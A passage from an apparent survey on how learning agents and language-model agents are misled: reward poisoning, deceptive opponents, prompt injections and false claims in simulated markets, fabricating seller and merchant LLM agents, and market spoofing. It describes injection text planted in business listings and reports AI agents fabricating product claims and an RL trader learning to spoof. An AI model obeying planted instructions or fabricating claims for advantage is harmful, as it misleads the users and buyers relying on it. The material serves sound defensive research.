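An attacker using a method designed for single learners sees only each learner's own actions and rewards. Suppose the dataset has one record in which both learners played A, one in which both played B, and nine of each mixed combination. Each learner earned an average of 1.2 from its ten plays of A and 1.8 from its ten plays of B, so B looks better. To close the gap of 0.6, the attacker would have to change each learner's rewards by a total of just over 6, or just over 12 for the two together. The averages are misleading because each learner happened to play A mostly when the other played B, and B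 mostly when the other played A. Anyone who assessed the dataset's security this way would overestimate how hard it is to corrupt.

Wu and colleagues study an attacker that tries to make the target a dominant strategy. If it succeeds, the attacker can control any learner that avoids actions that are always worse than another, without knowing the learner's method. However, the dataset has to contain every combination of actions. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one is missing, there are learners the attacker cannot be sure of controlling.

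The number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners, and the total change the attacker must make to the rewards can grow with it. In the paper's worst case, the recorded rewards are the opposite of what the attacker needs. With two actions each, rewards between -1 and 1, one record per combination and negligible uncertainty, the theorem gives a minimum total change of about 8 for two learners and about 10,240 for ten. The attack in rock-paper-scissors needs fewer combinations because it aims only for a unique equilibrium, but that result covers only two-player zero-sum games.

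In 2023, the researchers knew of no defence designed for several learners using offline data, and suggested robust statistics as a starting point. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* that small changes to a single learner's training data could badly impair its planning while evading the standard filters they tested.

### False feedback while the agents learn

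An attacker who interferes during live learning also faces limits. Liu and Lai prove that for some games and target policies, an attack that only replaces actions and reacts only to the current situation cannot be both successful and efficient. The same is true of attacks that only change rewards, if the average rewards stay within their original range.

Both proofs rely on the attacker's need to limit how much it changes the rewards. When the learners follow the target, an efficient attacker must leave their rewards unchanged most of the time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target earns one learner 0. The attacker can't make any alternative look worse than 0 without leaving this range, so it can't make the target look strictly best. If it can use rewards outside the range, it can always succeed, but the unusual values make the attack easy to detect.

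An attacker that can change both actions and rewards does not face this obstacle. Liu and Lai prove that such an attacker can efficiently steer any group of no-regret learners toward a target policy without knowing the game in advance, as long as that policy earns every learner some reward. For example, suppose two learners each have a regret of at most 1,000 over a million steps, and the target policy always earns each of them at least 0.5 per step. The learners are then expected to depart from the target in at most 4,000 of their two million choices, and the attacker's expected cost is at most 8,000.

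In zero-sum games, a no-regret rule limits what an opponent can gain by misleading play, but it does not protect learners here because its guarantee applies to the rewards they receive, which are false. Both limits in the theorem are also proportional to the learners' regret, so the attacker's guarantee is stronger when the learners have lower regret.

### When the attacker is one of the players

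It is difficult to falsify a learner's own rewards if the learner already knows what it wants. The learner usually knows less about its opponent's preferences, and the opponent can lie about them. In *Inception*, McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the learner chooses Up or Down and the opponent chooses Left or Right. The learner earns 1 if it plays Up against Right or Down against Left, and nothing otherwise. The opponent earns 5 if it plays Left against Up, and nothing otherwise.

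A learner that knows this expects Left and plays Down, so it earns 1 and the opponent earns 0. If the opponent spreads false information that makes the learner think the opponent prefers Right, the learner plays Up. The opponent then plays Left and earns 5, while the learner earns 0. Unlike the attacker who imitated another type in a security game, this opponent doesn't have to keep up the deception over many rounds, because the learner accepts the information without question.

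A learner that ignores all claims about the opponent can play Up and Down with equal probability, which earns it an average of 0.5 against any opponent. The opponent then plays Left and earns 2.5. McMahan and colleagues point out that an opponent that knows the learner's rewards can still exploit that knowledge when the learner ignores what it is told.

An attacker may also change the behaviour of a player that the learner trains with. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this implicit poisoning. The learner finds its best response to the changed behaviour, which may be a poor response to the player's normal behaviour. The attacker is penalised according to how much the player's behaviour during training differs from its normal behaviour.

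This attack is sometimes impossible. In the paper's example, the other player chooses a or b, and the learner can choose a, choose b or do nothing. The learner earns 1 if the choices match, 0 if they don't, and r, a fixed amount between 0 and 1, if it does nothing. The other player normally chooses a, so the learner's best choice is also a. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

If the other player chooses a with probability q, the learner can earn q by choosing a and 1 - q by choosing b. One of these is always at least 0.5. Doing nothing must beat both by some margin ε, so the attack can work only if

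r ≥ 0.5 + ε

Suppose the margin is 0.1. If r is 0.7, the attacker has to make the other player choose move a between 40% and 60% of the time, so it must change at least 40% of that player's moves. If r is 0.4, no behaviour by the other player will make the learner do nothing. An attacker who could rewrite rewards would raise r.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in games with many situations, even deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard. The problem is hard because the other player's behaviour affects both the learner's rewards and the situations the learner ends up in. If that behaviour affects only the rewards, and every situation keeps occurring under the target policy, the problem is easy. Like the hardness of finding the best deception, this result doesn't protect a learner in a small game.

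The researchers tested search methods for the attack in several small simulations. In one, the learner moved between nine locations and did best when it went in the same direction as the other player, whose normal policy was always to go left. The attacker wanted the learner to go right everywhere. In another, the learner managed a warehouse's stock while the attacker controlled demand. The attack became harder when the other player followed the attacker's instructions less often. It also became harder when the learner would accept any nearly optimal policy, since the target policy then had to beat the alternatives by a wider margin.

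For some settings, the search found no solution. This doesn't prove that none existed, because the outcome also depended on how the researchers had tuned the search. Still, the simulations show that an attacker can often find a workable plan despite the theorem about the general problem.

They also tested neural-network learners, which had to move towards a goal while the attacker tried to make them stop short of it. For each setting, they trained five versions of the attacker and five learners against each version. When the search gave enough weight to the attacker's aim, the trained attackers came closer to achieving it than attackers that moved at random or followed a simple fixed rule.

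### One false signal in a network of learners

A learner can also pick up an error from others who have been misled. Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) simulated this in *Fake News in Social Networks* with ten agents who had to judge whether a claim was true. Each agent received one private signal at the start, a number that averaged 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. In each of 20 periods, every agent endorsed or opposed the claim after seeing its neighbours' earlier choices, and earned a reward if it was right. The agents were neural networks that learned their strategies over 50,000 practice games.

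An agent that relied only on its own signal would be right about 69% of the time. If all ten agents could pool their signals perfectly, they would be right about 94% of the time. Without interference, the trained agents started near 69% and approached 94% as they learned from each other's choices. This happened almost at once when every agent could see all the others, but took about 12 periods when they formed a ring in which each agent watched only one neighbour.

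The researchers then shifted one agent's signal by 3 towards the wrong answer, so that it pointed the wrong way more than 99% of the time. Even if the agents pooled their signals perfectly but didn't suspect anything, the shift would lower their accuracy from 94% to 74%, because it moves the average of ten signals by 0.3.

The simulated agents lost different amounts of accuracy depending on the shape of the network and which agent the attacker chose. In a network where a few agents had many links, as in many social networks, average accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points. In a star, where all the other agents are linked only to a central one, it fell by 10 to 40 points, and attacking the central agent did the most damage. In the ring, learning failed altogether, which fits Mostagir and colleagues' calculations for a similar network.

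An attacker that knew the agents' private signals did roughly twice as much damage by targeting an agent with a weak signal as by targeting one at random, except where the damage had already levelled off. With a shift of 3, the damage stopped growing once the target's signal was weak enough that the shift always made the target choose wrongly. An agent with a strong signal in the right direction is harder to mislead because the signal offsets part of the shift.

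Training with an attacker present reduced the damage considerably. After Aymanns and colleagues retrained the agents in games where an attacker shifted the signal of one randomly chosen agent, the loss of accuracy ranged from 0 to 12 points, depending on the network and the target. They explain that these agents learned to be more careful about their neighbours' choices, and probably also gave less weight to their own signals.

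These figures come from a single model with ten agents, and no theorem guarantees similar results in larger networks. The retrained agents also faced the same kind of attack in testing as in training, with a single false signal. The experiment therefore supports training against a known form of manipulation, but an attacker who can see how the agents have adapted may switch to one they have never encountered.

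## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent can form an opponent model without further training. Its developer fixes the language model's parameters before release, so the agent then learns about a counterpart only from text, such as the history of their dealings, ratings, messages from the counterpart and notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. The software around the language model places this text in its context, the input it reads before each decision. A learner that counts past moves gives each record a fixed weight, but no formula sets how much a record influences a language model, so researchers have to find out by changing the text and observing what the agent does.

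Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied such inference in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds, and defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round. The agents were small sequence models trained only on this game, not language models, but like language-model agents they had to learn about each opponent from their context. Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and the rest against simple programs, each with its own fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the moves.

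With this training, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers told them at the start who their opponent was or trained them only against other learning agents. In both cases they had little reason to learn how to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves.

The ability to adapt also makes an agent exploitable. Weis and colleagues took an agent that had learned to adapt to the simple programs, stopped its training, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by playing so that the first agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms. This extortion requires no false records, and the victim may even predict its opponent correctly. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues expect something similar in large language models, which also learn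 from their context, but they did not test any.

### Longer histories and invented ones

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of a game's history language-model agents could see. The researchers tested seven openly available models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players decide whether to trust each other. Each game lasted 500 rounds, and the agents saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent ones. All the players in a game ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated each setting three times.

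Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two past rounds visible and 20.6% with 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5%. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or more at every history length of two or more rounds.

The histories in this main experiment were genuine, so it shows that agents are sensitive to the records they see but does not measure the effect of forgery. Among the forms of manipulation, it most closely resembles a shifted sampling distribution, because a short extract and a long one can both be accurate and still lead to different behaviour. In one test, two Llama-4-Scout agents played the same trust game, and the one that saw 80 rounds of its history cooperated 28 percentage points less than the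 one that saw two. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which then stays in the visible history for many rounds and discourages trust.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed agents in the trust game a history of 80 rounds, of which 78 were invented rounds of mutual cooperation and the latest two were real. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though less when more of the real rounds remained. The agents always saw 80 rounds, so the content of the records must have caused the change.

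Liu and colleagues used the invented rounds to separate the effect of content from that of length, not to simulate an attack. But the rounds are planted samples, and the result suggests that an opponent able to write to an agent's memory could make it more trusting. The opponent's gain would depend on how quickly the agent reacts once real betrayals appear among the recent rounds.

Agents can also respond very differently to similar records depending on how they reason. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but cooperated only 6.9% of the time when it had to reason in writing first. Agents often listed past defections in their written reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. The researchers also gave Mistral-7B extra training on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. This raised its cooperation rate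 with 80 visible rounds to about 96% or more in all four games, from as little as 17% before. Such an agent does well against copies of itself, but it might be too forgiving against an opponent that wants to exploit it.

### False claims in a simulated market

Agents often have to choose between sellers they have never dealt with, and must rely on what the sellers write about themselves. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated market where some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the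 researchers ran each experiment five times.

To test how well agents resisted manipulation, the researchers added false or manipulative text to business descriptions. One version listed fake credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin guide. Another included invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third contained a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more contained prompt injections, which are instructions disguised as part of the agent's own orders. One injection told agents always to choose the business, and the other announced an emergency and told them not to contact its competitors. The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulated business.

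Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, typically making fewer than one of their three payments to the manipulating business. The main exception was in the restaurant market, where the fake emergency led Gemini 2.5 Flash to make an average of 1.6 payments to that business. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often directed all their payments to the manipulator. Fake credentials and invented popularity also increased payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B made few payments to manipulators, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

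A business could influence even the more resistant models without lying, by replying quickly. In a separate test, every model accepted its first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did so every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gives the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent that stops at the first offer has a sample of one, which comes from whichever business replies fastest.

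### Why filters for instructions miss false information

Developers often defend agents against prompt injection by training them to recognise instructions in the documents they retrieve. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that this leaves agents open to attackers who simply lie. In one of his examples, a website sells an airline ticket for £100 and tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. Another website charges the same price but falsely promises to refund 90% of it after three days.

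A filter can catch the first website because it gives the agent an order. The second website only describes an offer, which would be worth taking if it were true. If the agent believes the offer, it expects to pay £10 and buys the ticket, because its user asked for the cheapest one. If the promise is false, the user loses another £90. A filter can't catch a false offer like this, because an honest seller could have written the same words. The agent can tell an honest seller from a dishonest one only with outside evidence about the claim or its source.

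Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases, ten in each of six areas, such as finance and healthcare. In each case, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. On average, the models passed on 88.6% of the documents, including 99.5% of those about fake charities, the highest rate. He then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the document, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows the percentage of misleading documents that five of the models passed on.

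| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ | 98.3 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 31.7 |

The refutations and warnings were very effective, but Schlichtkrull wrote them himself, so they were always right. He notes that the best automated systems judge only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. The scores also count only the misleading documents that a model accepted, so a model that rejected every document would score perfectly. The documents did not record an opponent's behaviour, although an agent that accepts a fake charity's account of itself might well accept a seller's.

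### Sellers that rewrite their own descriptions

Schlichtkrull's models date from 2025 or earlier. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested much newer ones in a market for real software tools. They selected ten tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. For each platform, they prepared 360 questions by combining 30 products or accounts with 12 kinds of information, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. They ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each question. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools could answer none.

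The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer chose a tool from descriptions of up to 300 characters. It saw no names, prices or ratings, and it had no memory of earlier questions.

Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw the original description, a real example of the tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool. Its instructions were to get its tool chosen more often, and included nothing about honesty or exaggeration. Five models were tested as sellers, and all ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. Across 20 markets, buyers made 166,320 choices.

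The descriptions came to claim more in every market, and every seller model added some false claims. Tang and colleagues also counted claims that contradicted the example output the seller had seen. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with an average of 4.7 such claims per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. No other model ended with more than 0.8. The Gemini sellers also copied their most successful rivals, and in one round the descriptions of six tools opened with the same sentence.

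With Gemini sellers, the share of Amazon questions that buyers got answered fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 74–80% to 40%, compared with 35% for random choice. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and picked the first one on the list for 61–79% of questions, which was almost the same as choosing at random because the researchers shuffled the list each time. Tools that could answer fewer than 10% of the questions received 867 to 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each of these markets, although no buyer had chosen them under the original descriptions.

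If every tool is described as returning a product's specifications, a buyer with no other evidence can't tell the good tools from the useless ones, even by reading the descriptions more carefully.

With the other four seller models, buyers' success never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level, and it rose in 11 of 16 markets. Many of the added claims were true, and they helped buyers choose between capable tools. Still, the best tool's share of choices on Amazon fell from about 63% to 47% with sellers running on Grok 4.6 and to 21% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly because buyers switched to other capable tools.

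In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added a sentence to the Gemini sellers' instructions asking them to claim only what their tools return, and the exaggeration became mild. But a seller's owner writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out.

The contrast with Magentic Marketplace suggests that the kind of claim matters as well as the model. A customer's agent cannot learn from a fake award whether a restaurant serves a particular dish, and it can ask the restaurant. The false claims about tools concerned exactly what the buyer needed to know, and the buyer had nobody to ask. Even recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed under those conditions.

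Real buyers may have more information, such as ratings or their own past purchases, and a buyer that remembered its failures would probably stop choosing useless tools. The customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace also had no history with the businesses and did not learn from earlier transactions. The losses in both markets are therefore a better guide to first encounters than to repeated dealings.

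### Punishing sellers for complaints

A platform that cannot check a seller's claims in advance can still gather evidence after a sale. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested a penalty based only on customer complaints. They built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, with merchant agents running on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each merchant saw some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. They measured fabrication as the percentage of false attributes among those the merchant added.

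Under competitive pressure, this share was between 63% and 80% even though the merchants had instructions to be honest. The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction, but only a warning that described the reputation penalty helped much. It reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the other two models stayed above 70%.

When the same models acted as buyers and had to choose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the false one at least 95% of the time. Gemma-3-27B did so 80% of the time with one invented feature and at least 90% with several. This choice makes sense for a buyer that takes listings at face value, because the false listing appears to offer everything the honest one does and more. To avoid being misled, the buyer would have to treat a long list of attractive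 features as a possible sign of dishonesty.

The platform in this model knows only how often customers complain, and some complaints are mistaken. After each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D - τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, because honest sellers also receive some complaints. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, whose false claims customers are less likely to question. In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with a reputation of zero. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, while the other penalties tested cost them between 4% and 11%.

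The penalty reduced the sales of dishonest merchants but had almost no effect on what they wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers also gave merchants whose reputation had dropped a note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. When merchants kept the lesson in memory, the note with instructions reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

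The merchants apparently did not connect their falling reputation with their false claims until something prompted them to look for a cause. But the note is part of the merchant's own software, and an owner who profits from false listings has little reason to install it. Yang and colleagues also assume that false complaints are honest mistakes. On a real platform, a rival could file false complaints deliberately, and these planted samples would drive buyers away from an honest seller.

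### Giving a single offer less weight

Most of the agents in these experiments accepted what they read too readily. In contrast, *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that uses a language model only to write messages. Separate code estimates what the opponent is like and calculates each move. The agent was entered in the GLEE competition, where agents bargain, negotiate over prices and try to persuade each other. Its opponents were a mix of people and AI agents that the designer did not control.

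In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay makes it worth less to them. Each player has a discount factor, which is the share of a payoff's value that remains if it comes one round later. If δ₁ is the proposer's factor and δ₂ is the opponent's, the standard theory gives the proposer a share of

(1 - δ₂)/(1 - δ₁δ₂)

A more patient opponent can therefore hold out for more. Arnold's agent did not know its opponent's factor and estimated it from the opponent's demands. In one game, a single demand raised the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, and the agent made a large concession. An agent whose own factor is 0.9, for example, would claim 69% of the money at the first estimate and only 47% at the second. An opponent could exploit this by opening with an extreme demand to appear patient.

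Arnold changed the agent so that each new demand moves the estimate only part of the way, and later demands count for more as evidence accumulates. He did this to deal with erratic opponents, but the method resembles the Bayesian discounting of records that could be forged. Against a simulated rational opponent, the average error after three consistent demands fell from 0.053 to 0.023.

In price negotiations, the agent also ignored counteroffers when estimating what the opponent would accept, and updated its estimate only when the opponent rejected a price outright. Arnold treats such a rejection as a verified limit, but an opponent can reject a price it would accept, hoping for a better one.

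In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether its product is good and recommends it to a buyer who doesn't. When Arnold's agent played the buyer, it at first occasionally bought from sellers it had stopped trusting, to give them another chance. In a sample of 102 live games, only 4.2% of these purchases were of good products, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers, so he removed the second chances. When the agent played the seller, it sometimes recommended bad products, and buyers accepted most of these recommendations. The acceptance rate probably overstates how gullible buyers were in general, because the agent stopped bluffing after three refusals in a row and so aimed more of its bluffs at buyers who had been accepting.

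Arnold measured the value of opponent modelling by replacing the agent's estimates with fixed assumptions. He ran 400 simulated games of each kind against each of 11 types of opponent. The average score hardly changed in bargaining (0.238 with the estimates and 0.234 without) or in negotiation (-0.251 and -0.262). In persuasion, the agent scored lower with the estimates (0.269) than without (0.312). Arnold accepts the lower score in exchange for protection against deceptive opponents. He did not measure how much each estimate contributed in live games, where the agent finished 55th out of 198 teams.

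## Evidence from real markets and reputation registries

An exchange for shares or cryptocurrencies publishes a limit order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Traders use it to predict each other. For example, if the offers to buy far outweigh the offers to sell, the price is more likely to rise. But a trader can cancel an offer at any time before somebody accepts it, and some traders post large offers only to influence what others expect. Regulators call this spoofing. It is a form of staged behaviour, since the offers are real and anyone could accept them until they are cancelled.

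Public registries of ratings for AI agents have a different weakness: anyone can plant ratings in them. Researchers can study both markets and registries because the records are public, but they can rarely tell from the records why someone added an entry.

### How a spoofer moves a price

*On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a trader who wants to buy two shares. Sellers offer one share at 10 and the next at 11, so buying two now costs 21. If the trader waits, every price moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise. The two shares then cost 23 or 19, for an average of 19 + 4p. At p = 0.5, waiting costs the same on average as buying now.

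The trader can also post an offer to sell one share at 11 while waiting. Others see more supply and expect the price to fall, which lowers the probability of a rise from p to p'. The danger is that somebody accepts the offer before the trader cancels it. This happens with probability q, and the trader then loses 1 by having to buy back the extra share. The average cost is

19 + 4p' + q

If the fake offer lowers the probability of a rise from p = 0.5 to p' = 0.4 and has a probability q = 0.1 of being accepted, the trader pays 20.7 on average, which is 0.3 less than by waiting. In general, spoofing is better than waiting if 4(p - p') is greater than q.

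Tao and colleagues represent other traders' beliefs by the imbalance of the order book, the share of visible volume made up of offers to buy. Offers can be weighted by their distance from the best price. If all offers count equally and the book holds 1,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is 50%. A fake offer to sell 500 shares lowers it to 1,000/2,500, or 40%. The traders in this model react mechanically to the imbalance and never consider that somebody might be spoofing, much like a learner that only counts its opponent's moves.

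The model predicts more spoofing when the fake offer is unlikely to be accepted, when prices react strongly to the imbalance, and when genuine supply and demand are roughly equal. A spoofer also does better to post the fake offer some distance from the best price, because others accept offers at the best price first.

### What the law requires and what order data show

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders also cancel offers, for example when new information changes what they think a share is worth, so a cancelled offer does not by itself prove spoofing. Byrd (2022) notes in *Learning Not to Spoof* that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, has also stated that reckless trading is not spoofing.

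The best-known penalty dates from 2020, when JP Morgan settled spoofing allegations for about $920 million. According to the CFTC's annual enforcement report, which Byrd cites, the penalty was a record, and the case was one of 16 spoofing cases that the regulator filed and resolved that year. A regulator can demand account records and messages between traders, which can reveal intent that public order data cannot. But a settlement does not establish how each fake offer changed other traders' beliefs. Prosecuted cases are also a selected sample of spoofing, since they include only the traders whom regulators caught.

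Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, looked for spoofing in real orders on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a neural network to predict how the price would move in the next second from the gap between the best buying and selling prices and from recent orders, including their size and distance from the current price. For each new order, they calculated whether a hypothetical trader with a genuine $100 order on the other side of the market would expect to do better with the new order in the book than without it, after allowing for the risk that somebody might accept the new order. If so, and if the new order was worth at least $4,500, they labelled it suspicious.

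They applied this test to 88.3 million orders posted over four days in December. (The paper gives the year as 2022 when it describes the data and as 2024 in its results.) About 8.6 million of the orders were large, and the test flagged about 31% of these.

| Large orders | Average size | Average distance from best price | Average price move in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | $25,291 | 0.0745% | 0.0015% |
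| Normal | $15,980 | 0.0406% | 0.0005% |

In the table, a price move is positive if it goes the way a spoofer would want. None of the suspicious large orders were at the best price, compared with 4.2% of the normal ones. Fabre and Challet also found bursts of suspicious orders with similar, round-number sizes, which suggests that a single trader posted them.

They take these differences to confirm that their method works. However, the method selects orders partly by their size, their distance from the best price and their predicted effect on the price, so the flagged orders would differ in these respects even if nobody was spoofing. The test also doesn't consider whether the trader later cancelled the order. It flags any order that could have helped a spoofer, whether or not a spoofer posted it.

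The order data contain only each order's price, size and time, and how the price moved afterwards. Everything else is an inference, including that one trader posted all the orders in a burst, that the trader meant to cancel them, and that others changed their minds because they saw them. If the price rose after a large offer to buy, the offer may have misled people, or the buyer may have correctly foreseen the rise. The data don't identify traders, so they can't show who lost money.

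### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange can make spoofing harder by hiding, or cloaking, part of the order book. Tao and colleagues describe an attempt in South Korea. Until the end of 2001, the Korea Exchange published the total volume of offers on each side of the market and the volume at each of the five best prices. A trader could therefore inflate the total with an offer so far from the current price that nobody was likely to accept it. At the start of 2002, the exchange stopped publishing the totals to try to stop spoofing, but began showing the ten best prices instead of five.

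The first change removed a figure that spoofers could easily falsify, and the second let them post orders at five additional visible prices, so comparing the amount of spoofing before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of hiding information. Tao and colleagues summarise a study of the Korean data that found that spoofing was profitable and that spoofers preferred volatile, low-priced shares in small and less transparent companies.

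Fabre and Challet's results give one reason to think cloaking could help. If the exchange showed only the volume at the best prices, a spoofer would have to post its fake offers there, where others are much more likely to accept them. In the example with two shares, this would increase q. But cloaking would also hide honest offers further from the best price. Tao and colleagues cite research suggesting that these offers help to predict prices, so traders who rely on them would predict prices somewhat less accurately even when nobody is spoofing.

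### Running a market with and without the spoofer

In a simulation, the experimenter can remove the spoofer and see how much the other traders would have earned. Byrd simulated a stock market with 1,010 traders besides the one he was studying. Ten were high-frequency traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Another 500 were value traders who compared the price with their own estimate of the stock's value, and the other 500 were random traders who placed bids and offers scattered around such an estimate.

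Byrd's spoofer first buys shares and then posts large offers to buy more just below the best current bid. The order-book traders see this apparent demand and bid the price up. The spoofer keeps moving its offers so that they stay close to the best bid without being accepted, then sells its shares and cancels the offers.

In a first experiment with 1,160 simulated trading days, the order-book traders lost money to the spoofer. Their losses grew with the size of the fake offers, up to a limit. The distance of the fake offers from the best price made no difference within the range Byrd tested. He then compared an honest trader with a spoofer, each following fixed rules. The table shows the average daily profit per trader in dollars.

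| | With an honest trader | With a spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Trader under study | 517 | 48,627 |
| Fastest order-book trader | 1,985 | -14,827 |
| Each of the other nine order-book traders | -1,654 | -158,853 |
| Each value trader | -30 | 531 |
| Each random trader | 55 | 2,261 |

The spoofer received about 3% of the money that the ten order-book traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 value and random traders, who took no part in the deception. A regulator that used the spoofer's profit to estimate the harm would therefore greatly underestimate what the deceived traders lost.

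Byrd presumes that the 1,000 value and random traders gained because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them. That would explain only a small part of the gains, since nine of the ten order-book traders were losing money even without the spoofer. More likely, the deceived traders overpaid for shares, most of which they bought from the value and random traders.

Byrd also replaced the fixed rules with a program that learned by trial and error and had no goal except profit. It learned to spoof on its own. With this spoofer, the order-book traders' losses kept growing up to the largest size tested, although the spoofer's own profit peaked at a smaller size.

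| Size of fake offers (shares) | Spoofer's average daily profit ($) | Average daily loss of each slower order-book trader ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 23,644 | 118,565 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 293,520 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | 499,619 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | 546,697 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | 614,292 |
| 2,500 | 61,764 | 756,587 |

The learned spoofer occasionally suffered very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its fake offers. This would fit Tao and colleagues' model, in which a spoofer has to weigh the effect on the price against the risk of having to trade.

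The program produced the pattern that regulators look for, but nobody had told it to deceive other traders. Byrd suggests that because such spoofing is inadvertent, it may not violate current US rules, even though the deceived traders lose just as much.

These dollar amounts depend on Byrd's choice of traders, so they do not predict losses on a real exchange. But because he could run the market with and without spoofing, they support the conclusion that the fake offers caused the order-book traders' losses in this market. Fabre and Challet's data cannot support a causal conclusion like this.

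### Ratings of AI agents on three blockchains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the ERC-8004 registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. By then they held about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

An owner can get around the registry's only rule against self-review by using a second account, so the researchers looked for groups of reviewers that might belong to one party. An account on these blockchains needs currency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent it the first payment. The researchers traced these payments back through earlier accounts. If several reviewers led back to the same original funder, the researchers flagged all of those reviewers as Sybil identities. They left out cases where the funder was a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, because many unrelated people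 may use the same one.

They then removed all ratings from flagged reviewers and recalculated the average score of each agent that still had ratings from other reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
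| Agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
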